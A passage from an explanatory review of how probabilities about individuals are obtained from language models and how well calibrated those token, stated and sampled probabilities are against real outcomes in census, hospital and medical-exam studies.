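The survey also differed from medical practice. The practitioners had no reference tools, and they had to write down a probability before they saw a test result, which many of them never do at work. One told Morgan's team that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". Many worked in teaching hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker, so a high estimate may have been reasonable for the patients they usually see. The estimates were still inaccurate, but these differences suggest that asking for a percentage may show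 clinicians' judgment at its worst. Researchers have since given the same cases to language models, to which these objections don't apply.

De Alencastro and colleagues provide the best evidence that doctors' decisions can be sounder than their probability estimates. They asked the general practitioners how likely the disease was and what they would do, then compared the decisions with what the scoring systems recommend. For appendicitis, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the decisions agreed with the true probability at 0.74 but with the doctors' own estimates at only 0.61. In 318 answers, the doctors put the chance of appendicitis in the study's low range, below about 50%, yet in 124 of those they chose further tests or treatment.

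That is reasonable, since a 30% chance of appendicitis is enough to justify a scan. But it means the doctors were responding to the patient's signs more reliably than their percentages suggest, so a colleague who saw only the percentage would have received the less accurate part of their judgment.

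## How is a probability about a person obtained from a language model?

A researcher can get a probability about a person from a language model in several ways, which can give very different results for the same person. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher can read those probabilities, ask the model to write a percentage, ask it a yes-or-no question many times and count the answers, or train a separate program on the numbers inside the model.

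### From a row in a table to a question

Most tests start with a table of people and their recorded outcomes. Cruz and colleagues wrote software called folktexts that turns rows of US census data into prompts. Suppose one row describes a 50-year-old man who works 40 hours a week, and the question is whether he earned more than $50,000 in the past year.

The prompt begins with the population, stating that the facts describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents. A statistical formula does not need this step, because the data used to fit it define the population. A language model has learned from text about many populations, and the same facts imply a different chance of earning $50,000 in 1990 or in Portugal.

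The software then uses the census codebook to translate each code into a short line of text that gives, for example, the man's age or sex. The prompt ends with a question adapted from the census questionnaire and two possible answers, below $50,000 and above $50,000.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, did much the same with the records of 660 hospital patients. Their template describes a hospitalised patient who is getting worse, then lists blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results with their units. The researchers asked about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Naming a population in the prompt does not give the model its base rate. In this group, for example, 43% had sepsis, which nobody could have guessed from the template.

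### Reading the answer tokens

To get a token probability, the researcher labels the two answers A and B, stops the model just before it answers, and reads the probabilities of those two letters. If A means that the man earned more than $50,000, his score is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Models often favor a particular answer letter or position regardless of the answer's content, so Cruz and colleagues ask the question with the answers in both orders and average the two scores.

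| Order of the answers | P(A) | P(B) | Score for "above $50,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is below, B is above | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20 |
| A is above, B is below | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.40 |

The average is 30%. Swapping the letters moved the score by 20 points, though nothing about the man changed. Averaging works when the model's preference for one letter is moderate, as it is here. But if a model nearly always picks A, the two scores might be 2% and 98% for everybody, and the average of 50% would give no information about the person.

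Dividing by P(A) + P(B) also discards the probability of everything else the model might have written, such as the start of a full sentence. The discarded probability was 10% in the first row. If the two letters had a combined probability of only 2%, the calculation would still give a score between 0 and 1, but that score would be based on replies the model rarely gives.

### Why a token probability need not be an outcome probability

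A base model learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. At each step its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper score, like the Brier score, so the model does best if its probabilities match how often each token follows that kind of text.

A perfectly trained model would therefore be calibrated for predicting text. Its probability for "yes" would be the share of similar passages in which "yes" comes next, whereas an outcome probability is the share of similar people who have the outcome. The two probabilities would be equal if the training text contained many records like this man's, each describing a person drawn at random from the population and followed by that person's outcome.

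Authors choose which cases to write about, so text doesn't reliably reflect how often outcomes occur. A textbook that describes a patient with fever, a racing pulse and falling blood pressure, and then asks whether she has sepsis, usually does so because she has it. If 80% of such passages answer yes but only 20% of such patients on a real ward have sepsis, a perfect predictor of text would still give a probability of 80%.

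Gao and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, and found that their token probabilities hardly depended on the patient. Every one fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, though the three conditions affected 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients. It is odd that two models of such different sizes produced the same narrow range. The prompt or the calculation may be partly responsible, and the result is a weak guide to other models. Cruz and colleagues found that most models' token probabilities ranked people well on the census question. A model trained on text can therefore produce token probabilities that carry information about a person, but only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether they do.

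### How instruction tuning can push answers towards 0 or 1

Chat assistants are base models that have been further trained to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning. Cruz and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of the same models. The base versions' token scores clustered around 50%, while the tuned versions' scores were often near 0% or 100%.

They checked whether this depended on how much information the prompt contained. They first gave the model Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, which cannot justify near-certainty about income, and then added two facts at a time. The standard deviation of the scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base version and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned version. Both versions gave less confident scores when the prompt contained fewer facts, but the tuned version's scores were far more spread out at every step.

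Cruz and colleagues do not explain the effect. A likely cause is that instruction tuning rewards good answers instead of accurate frequencies. Suppose 30% of people like this man earn more than $50,000, and the model earns one point for each correct answer. If it answers "above" with probability q, its expected score is

0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which is highest when q = 0. The model does best by never answering "above". Next-token training on the same cases would instead maximise 0.3 ln(q) + 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = 0.3. So the reward pushes the token probability from 30% towards zero, even though nothing about the population has changed.

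Training on exam questions with a single right answer also pushes the model to put all its probability on one answer, because any probability on a wrong letter lowers the score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

### Asking the model to state a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability, which works with any chat assistant because it needs no special access. Cruz and colleagues ask for the probability, as a number between 0 and 1, that a person's income is above $50,000. They begin the reply with "0." so that digits come next, then choose the most likely numeric token at each of the next two steps.

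A model asked to state a probability may write "30%" only because similar numbers are common in such replies. But the question asks for a frequency, and training text contains many frequencies, in sources such as census reports and medical reviews. The model may be able to use these more directly when it gives a percentage than when it chooses a lettered answer.

The probabilities that language models state as numbers tend to fall on a few round values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé prompted Qwen3-32B to label film-review sentences as positive or negative and give a confidence level for each label. It used eight different numbers across the whole data set, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. These numbers express confidence in an answer, but Cruz and colleagues saw the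 same bunching in the probabilities of outcomes.

When estimates bunch at a few values, many people get the same score, and a hospital cannot use the scores to choose among them. A probability between 0 and 1 written to two decimal places also cannot express a risk between 0% and 1%, such as the chance of breast cancer before a routine mammogram.

### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "20%", it has also computed probabilities for the digits it did not write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to calculate a weighted average:

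score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

Suppose a model writes 20%, having given the tens digit a probability of 0.2 for "1", 0.5 for "2" and 0.3 for "3", and the units digit a probability of 0.6 for "0" and 0.4 for "5". Weighted by these probabilities, the tens digit contributes 2 + 10 + 9 = 21 and the units digit contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the score is 23%. If the model also writes 20% for a second person but gives more probability to "1" as the tens digit, that person would get a lower score, which breaks the tie between them.

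On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from 8 to at least 630 with no extra requests to the model. The formula is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit depend on which tens digit the model wrote. After a "1", for example, the next digit might almost always be "5". Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the tens digit contributes most of the total.

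The method also assumes that each digit is one token, which is not true of every model. It can overestimate low risks if the model can write either one digit or two, because the formula treats a first digit of "5" as fifty even when the answer is "5%". Asking for two digits every time, as in "05", avoids this.

### Asking the same question many times

Someone without access to token probabilities can ask the model "Will this patient return within 30 days?" 100 times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. The answers vary only if the model picks its tokens with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with the probability it computed, so if the answer is a single token, the share of "yes" answers estimates the token probability with a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. This takes 100 queries,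 while reading the token probability directly takes one.

Lower temperatures favour the more likely answer. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gives "yes" a token probability of 30% answers "yes" about 16% of the time, and at 0 it always answers "no". The number of samples also limits the possible scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues take four samples, so their scores can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

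A more basic objection is that the question asks for a yes or no. A sensible forecaster who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of returning will answer no every time, so the share of "yes" answers will be zero rather than 30%. One alternative is to ask for a percentage each time and average the replies. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, averaging four replies took about four times as much computation as weighting the digits of one.

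### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may already contain the conclusion. If it ends "so she will probably return", the probability of the answer token "yes" may be 99%, because "yes" naturally follows that sentence.

Write x for the patient's record and r for one chain of reasoning. The model's overall probability of answering "yes" is

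P(yes | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(yes | x, r),

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. Reading the answer token once gives only P(yes | x, r) for a single chain. Suppose seven chains in ten lead to "yes" with probability 99% and the other three lead to it with probability 2%. The average is 70%, but any one reading shows 99% or 2%.

Estimating the average requires repeated sampling, which takes more computation. Making the model answer without reasoning avoids this, but it measures a different and possibly worse way of using the model.

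### Who can still read token probabilities?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read the probability of every token. Users of commercial models see only the probabilities that the company's interface returns. OpenAI's interface can return the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*. These can include all ten digits, or the letters A and B, if they rank among the top 20.

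As of late 2026, developers cannot get token probabilities from OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, do not. Developers also cannot set the temperature while a model is reasoning, and newer models reject requests for several replies at once, so each repeated sample takes a separate request.

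Merdjanovska and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Bedrock service among the interfaces that return no token probabilities. They also list OpenAI, although some of its models do return them. A model that normally returns them may not do so for every reply format. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of token probabilities when the request required a fixed structure for the reply.

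Research on token probabilities relies heavily on open-weight models and older commercial ones. Outside researchers studying GPT-6 Astra have to work with the text it generates.

### Training a classifier on the model's internal representations

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal representations, before it computes token probabilities. Gao and colleagues took the last layer's list for each token in a patient's record and combined these into one list per patient by keeping the largest value at each position. The combined list had 4,096 numbers for Mistral-7B and 8,192 for Llama3-70B. They then trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict each diagnosis from these lists.

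The classifier must be trained on patients whose diagnosis is already known, in this case from physicians' review of their charts. Gao and colleagues split the 660 patients into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so that no classifier was tested on patients it had learned from. Each classifier learned from 528 patients, of whom about 58 had heart failure. So few cases for thousands of inputs risks the overfitting seen in the Thessaloniki diabetes model.

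This method came closest to an XGBoost classifier trained directly on the hospital measurements, which Gao and colleagues say is unsurprising because both learn from diagnosed patients. The language model here only turns the record into numbers. The classifier trained on those numbers learns the local base rate from the labelled patients, as an actuarial table does, and it will have the same problems as the table if the hospital applies it to a different population.

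### Turning words into numbers

A chatbot often describes a complication as "unlikely" instead of giving a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

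They also tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate request what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25, and four models did worse.

Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models' answers vary less, but did not bring them closer to the human values. It also caused some strange errors. When GPT-OSS-20B had to explain what "almost certain" means, it sometimes confused the probability of an event with the probability of a text, and estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to appear in ordinary text. In one case it answered 1%.

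Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite direction by giving nine models lists of simulated risk estimates and asking each model to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". On a scale where 1 means that phrases expressing greater likelihood always went with higher risks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and no other model scored above 0.78. GPT-5.4's choices were off from published numerical ranges for the phrases by 8 points on average, and most of the other models' choices were off by 24 to 41.

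The two studies disagree about whether a model's words understate or overstate risk. Petridis and colleagues found that a model's "unlikely" stands for a higher number than a reader's, so a reader would underestimate the risk. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that the models tended to choose phrases that overstated it. The studies used different tasks, different human benchmarks and mostly different models, and GPT-5.4's overstatement was only about one point, so readers can't apply a general correction. Both studies also gave the model the word or the risk, so neither measured the accuracy of a model's own estimate about a person. A patient who reads that a complication is "unlikely" would do better to ask for a percentage.

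## Which is better calibrated, the number a model states or its token probability?

A model's stated probability and its token probability for the same person can differ widely. Only a few studies have checked both against what was true of real people.

### Income estimates for 160,000 people

Cruz and colleagues made the most extensive comparison, testing 17 models, eight base and nine instruction-tuned. They gave each model ten facts about each of 160,000 census respondents, and obtained both a token probability and a stated probability that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. About 37% of the respondents did. Here are the results for seven of the models.

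| Model | ECE: token | ECE: stated | AUC: token | AUC: stated | Brier: token | Brier: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (tuned) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Yi 34B (tuned) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2B (tuned) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
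| Mixtral 8x7B (base) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

For comparison, an XGBoost classifier trained on 1.5 million other respondents had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUC of 0.90.

GPT-4o mini's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities. The average gap from the observed frequencies was 5 percentage points for stated probabilities and 24 for token probabilities, while the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.85. The token probabilities ranked people well, but their Brier score of 0.24 was slightly worse than the 0.23 that would result from giving everyone a 37% chance. The stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.16.

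Other models improved less. Llama 3 70B's ECE fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, and Yi 34B's rose slightly. Eight of the nine tuned models had a lower ECE when they stated a number, but five of the nine still had an ECE above 0.20.

ECE alone is a bad way to choose between the methods, as Gemma 2B's results show. Its token probabilities were close to 100% for nearly everyone, which is about as miscalibrated as a score can be on this question. Yet small differences among them still separated higher earners from lower earners with an AUC of 0.73. When the model stated a number instead, its ECE fell by more than half, but its AUC fell to 0.50, the same as guessing.

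The AUC fell for eight of the nine tuned models, in most cases by 0.06 or less. Round numbers create ties, which probably explain part of the drop.

Cruz and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other census questions, about public health coverage, changes of address, employment and travel time. Across all five questions, stating a number improved calibration for the great majority of tuned models, but it lowered the AUC on four of the five. At least one model was remarkably well calibrated on each question, though not always the same one. Some of these successes may be luck, because 17 models and two methods gave 34 results per question. GPT-4o mini's result of 0.05 on income therefore doesn't show that its estimates of readmission risk can be trusted.

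### Opposite errors before and after instruction tuning

The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B have the same token AUC, 0.86, and both are right about 70% of the time if a score above 50% counts as "above $50,000". Cruz and colleagues compared this accuracy with each version's average confidence, meaning its average score for whichever answer it rated more likely. The base version's average confidence was about 63%, 7 points below its accuracy, and the tuned version's was about 91%, 22 points above its accuracy.

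In most of the other pairs too, the base model is underconfident and the tuned model is overconfident. In a hospital, the base model's error would hide differences between patients. The tuned model's error would turn moderate risks into near-certainties, which is worse for a doctor deciding whether a patient can safely go home.

When the models state a number instead, the tuned models' average confidence is close to their accuracy, and the base models become the more overconfident group.

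A plausible reason is that asking for a probability changes what counts as a good answer. Training that rewards correct answers pushes token probabilities towards 0% or 100%, but when the question asks for a probability, the correct answer may be 30%. Cruz and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that stating a number lowers ECE more consistently in tuned models than in base models, where it did so for only five in eight.

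### When both numbers fail

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, compared the two methods on the 660 hospital patients from their earlier work. The average AUC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated ones, so neither separated patients who had a condition from patients who did not. The records did contain useful information, since a classifier trained on Mistral-7B's internal representations reached an AUC of 0.71 for sepsis.

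The token probabilities still produced some respectable calibration figures. They all lay between 32.3% and 33.7%, so they fall into a single bin, and the formula for the ECE reduces to

ECE = |average score − base rate|.

Predicting 33% for every patient would give an ECE of 0.10 for sepsis, 0.17 for arrhythmia (irregular heartbeat) and 0.22 for heart failure. The models' token probabilities have similar ECEs.

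| | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| ECE of 33% for everyone | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, token | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Llama3-70B, token | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama3-70B, stated | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost on the measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

(Llama's three token figures would fit a constant score of about 36%, slightly outside the range that Gao and colleagues report, so the two results do not quite agree.)

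For sepsis, the token probabilities have a lower ECE than a classifier trained on the patients' measurements, but only because sepsis was very common in this group. On a ward where 5% of patients had sepsis, a score of 33% for everyone would have an ECE of 0.28.

Llama's stated probabilities for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77. If the model overestimated the risk throughout, its average estimate was about 88% for a condition that 11% of the patients had. The ECE fell to 0.01 when Gao and colleagues added each patient's sex to the prompt, and to 0.04 or 0.03 when they added race or ethnicity instead.

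A patient's sex cannot carry that much information about heart failure. More likely, the new wording led the model to write low numbers for nearly everyone, since answering 10% for every patient would also give an ECE of 0.01. Which method looks better calibrated depends on the prompt. Token probabilities have the lower ECE for all three conditions with the original prompt, but Llama's stated probabilities have the lower ECE for arrhythmia and heart failure once the prompt includes sex. With AUCs near 0.5, both methods rank patients by risk about as well as chance, so a doctor could not act on either.

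The models did much better on the census, where an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.83 by both methods. The reason is not obvious, but part of it may be that ordinary text connects a person's job and education with their pay much more often than it gives a patient's blood chemistry alongside a confirmed diagnosis.

### Scores that are too high or too low for everyone

The hospital results suggest that a model's main error may be about the base rate. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found signs of this in a much wider range of data. They tested the token probabilities of four instruction-tuned models on 31 data sets from fields such as medicine, finance, social surveys and transport. Some of the data sets are about flights or cars instead of people. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and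 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the median AUCs were 0.72 and 0.71. These figures cover only token probabilities, so they don't show which method is better calibrated, but the calibration curves show what kind of error the models make.

When scores are overconfident, the high ones are too high and the low ones are too low, so the calibration curve crosses the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. Many of the curves that Ren and colleagues plotted instead lie wholly or almost wholly on one side of the diagonal, so the scores are too high for everyone or too low for everyone.

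Suppose 8% of a bank's customers miss a payment. A model gives the safest customers a score of 20% when their true rate is 2%, and the riskiest a score of 70% when their true rate is 30%. The model ranks the customers correctly, but all its scores are too high. Asking this model to be less confident would not help, because moving its scores towards 50% would make the estimates for the safest customers worse.

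The ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average score and the base rate. When the calibration curve lies wholly on one side of the diagonal, every bin errs in the same direction and the ECE equals that gap.

Ren and colleagues present their result as contradicting earlier reports of overconfidence, but a tuned model may both spread its scores too widely and centre them in the wrong place. Which error dominates will depend on how far the true base rate is from the model's average score.

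Models can get base rates badly wrong, even when asked for them directly. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate population statistics. For percentages from a large US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. They did well on rare conditions and much worse on common ones. The questions were about groups, but a model that puts a condition's prevalence at half its true value will probably underestimate the risk for individuals too.

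Success on one question is also a poor guide to success on another, even when both are about the same group of patients. Ren and colleagues asked the models to predict other columns in the same tables, which brought the total to 316 tasks. Differences between data sets explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC, and the rest was variation among questions about the same data.

A model that gives nearly everyone the same score usually ranks people poorly, a sign that can be checked without outcome data. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.72 over all tasks but 0.84 over those where the standard deviation of its scores was at least 0.4. A wide spread of scores suggests better ranking but not good calibration, because a standard deviation of 0.4 requires many scores near 0% or 100%, and few outcomes in people's lives are that predictable.

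### Confidence in exam answers

Studies using medical exam questions measure a model's confidence in its answers, and token probabilities mostly do better than stated numbers in these studies. In *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024) gave six large open-weight models questions with two possible answers. Four of the five data sets consist of exam questions. The fifth covers facts recorded in patients' notes, such as marital status or tobacco use. None of the questions is about what will happen to a patient, although the paper's title refers to predictions.

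Token probabilities had a higher AUC than stated numbers in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and data set, by up to 0.08. Gu and colleagues noticed that the stated numbers were usually multiples of 10%. Some models also chose an answer and then gave it a probability below 50%.

The AUC in this study measures how well a score separates questions where option A is right from questions where option B is right, so a model can do well just by knowing the answers. Gemma 2 27B, for example, answered 83% of the US exam questions correctly. If it had attached the same confidence to every answer, its AUC would have been about 0.83. Its actual AUC was 0.85 with stated confidence and 0.90 with token probabilities, so the stated numbers added little to the answers themselves and the token probabilities added more. Gu and colleagues report no calibration measure, but they observe that both kinds of score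 were often extreme even when the answer was wrong.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Nine models answered about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's typical rating was between 90 and 100, and the ratings varied little. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100, but it got about 40% of the questions wrong.

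The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probabilities. GPT-4o had the highest AUC on both. When its token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. For its stated confidence, 95% were right above the best cut-off and 79% below it. Token probabilities would therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to double-check.

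The calibration results are less one-sided. Most models were overconfident by both methods, and the smaller ones were worse. For some of the larger models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. GPT-4o's average error was below 10 points with either method, and its Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probabilities.

GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 89% would also produce a Brier score of about 0.10. Saying "about 90%" every time would be badly wrong for outcome probabilities, which may be 2% for one patient and 40% for another.

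### Why the results seem to conflict

Stated probabilities seem better calibrated in the census study, but token probabilities seem better calibrated in the exam studies. Token probabilities usually rank cases better in both, as measured by AUC. The calibration results differ for several reasons.

One difference between the exam questions and the census question is the quantity being measured. If a model gets 89% of exam questions right, token probabilities near 100% are only 11 points too high on average. Extreme scores produce larger errors on the census question, where even XGBoost is right only 82% of the time.

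The answer also depends on the version of the model. Token probabilities are better calibrated for the base version of Llama 3 70B, but stated probabilities are slightly better for the tuned version.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) identifies another cause, the text that comes before the answer. Five open-weight chat models each answered four sets of questions, giving a short answer and a stated confidence for each question. Kim and Kang then kept the answer and stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts. These included the question alone and the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and the probability that the guess was right.

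| Confidence in the same answers | Average ECE | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUC than one token probability and a lower AUC than the other, although the answers are identical. Which method was better clearly reversed in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUC, and in 8 by ECE.

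The average token probability rose from 15% after the bare question to 73% after the full prompt. A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word reply gets little probability even if the model can answer correctly. Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to answer briefly. Stated confidence had already lost its lead when Kim and Kang asked only for a short answer, without mentioning confidence.

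The two token probabilities have nearly equal ECEs overall, but within a single combination the ECE changed by 0.287 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. To be well calibrated, token probabilities must be low for a model that is usually wrong and high for one that is usually right. The full prompt gave the better-calibrated token probabilities in 8 of the 10 combinations where the models got more than half the questions right, and in none where they got fewer than half right. As with the hospital patients, the ECE depended heavily on whether the average score was near the true frequency.

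This may help explain why earlier studies of answer confidence disagree. Kim and Kang cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, and Ni and colleagues (2024), who preferred token probabilities for less common questions. They also cite Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that agreement among repeated answers did better than stated confidence.

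Kim and Kang did not test outcome probabilities. Cruz and colleagues compare only the letters A and B, so probability lost to other replies doesn't affect their result, but the wording of the prompt could still change how a model ranks people. They also had to word the question differently for each method, so they compared two prompts as well as two methods.

### What longer reasoning does to confidence

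In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) also studied answer confidence, measuring how token probabilities change when a model reasons before answering. Seven models answered more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen answer for every model, and raised it more when the answer was wrong.

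Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which partly hides the damage to calibration. Over all questions, ECE rose for five of the seven models, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.13 to 0.11. On questions where a model chose the same answer with and without reasoning, so that its accuracy could not change, ECE rose for all seven. GPT-4o's rose from 0.07 to 0.09, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.06 to 0.21.

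Something similar may happen when models reason about patients. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting risk from medical records, reports that a model's reasoning typically supports one outcome instead of weighing the evidence on both sides. In the paper's example, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. A token probability read after one-sided reasoning is likely to be close to 0% or 100%.

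*TRIAGE* tests untrained models using the probability stated in a single reply, which takes much less compute than averaging the answers from many chains. But this efficiency is not evidence that the stated probability is well calibrated, and a number written at the end of a one-sided argument may still be too extreme.

Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably improve the numbers it states either. Hobor and colleagues varied reasoning effort on the population questions and found no consistent trend across models. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 37% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%.

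They also asked for a 95% interval around each estimate. Depending on the model and the effort, the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More effort widened the intervals somewhat but did not make them contain the true value significantly more often.

### Results for newer models

The language models in the outcome studies date from 2023 and 2024, and tests of 2026 models on real people's outcomes are hard to find. Models' confidence in their answers, at least, seems to have become better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECE of 0.069 and GPT-5 at its standard setting has 0.067, compared with 0.169 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. A human tester had an ECE of 0.053. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, so its low ECE does not come from getting nearly every answer right.

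*ProbabilityBench* (2026) comes closer to a test of outcome probabilities. It uses written cases from three artificial worlds, one of which concerns credit risk. The designers set the exact probability of each outcome, so they can compare a model's estimate with the true probability for a single case, which no set of real records allows. They measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability p and estimate q, this is

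p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only if q equals p. An estimate of 40% for a true probability of 20% gives an error of 0.09. An estimate of 22% for a true probability of 2% is also 20 points too high, but gives an error of 0.18, because the measure penalises the same gap more heavily when an event is rare.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average error on credit risk, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest in a peer review scenario. A model can have the lowest error in a comparison and still be poorly calibrated, and tests on artificial borrowers cannot establish whether its estimates match real default rates.

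Most people who ask a chatbot about their own risk will see only the number it states. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so good results for one are not evidence about the other.

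## How do language models compare with statistical models and clinicians on the same people?

A fair comparison gives each forecaster the same people, the same facts and the same outcome to predict. We can't tell whether the VRAG or GPT-4o mini is the better forecaster from the VRAG's AUC of 0.72 in Zurich and GPT-4o mini's 0.83 on the census question, because violence may be harder to predict than income. Few studies make a fair comparison, and fewer check calibration as well as ranking.

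### Models trained on a hospital's own patients

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees. Using hospital records, the models predicted whether inpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville would go home within 24 hours. They also predicted whether emergency department patients in MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital, would move to intensive care within 24 hours.

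The trees were trained on patients with known outcomes from the same hospital. Each GPT model assessed 1,500 patients per hospital, first with no examples and then with the facts and outcomes of five similar patients in the prompt.

| | Discharge: AUC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
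| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The trees ranked patients far better than either GPT model on both tasks. Their calibration curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal, while the curves for both GPT models were far from it. On discharges, GPT-4's Brier score was no better than the score from answering 50% for everyone, and GPT-3.5's was much worse.

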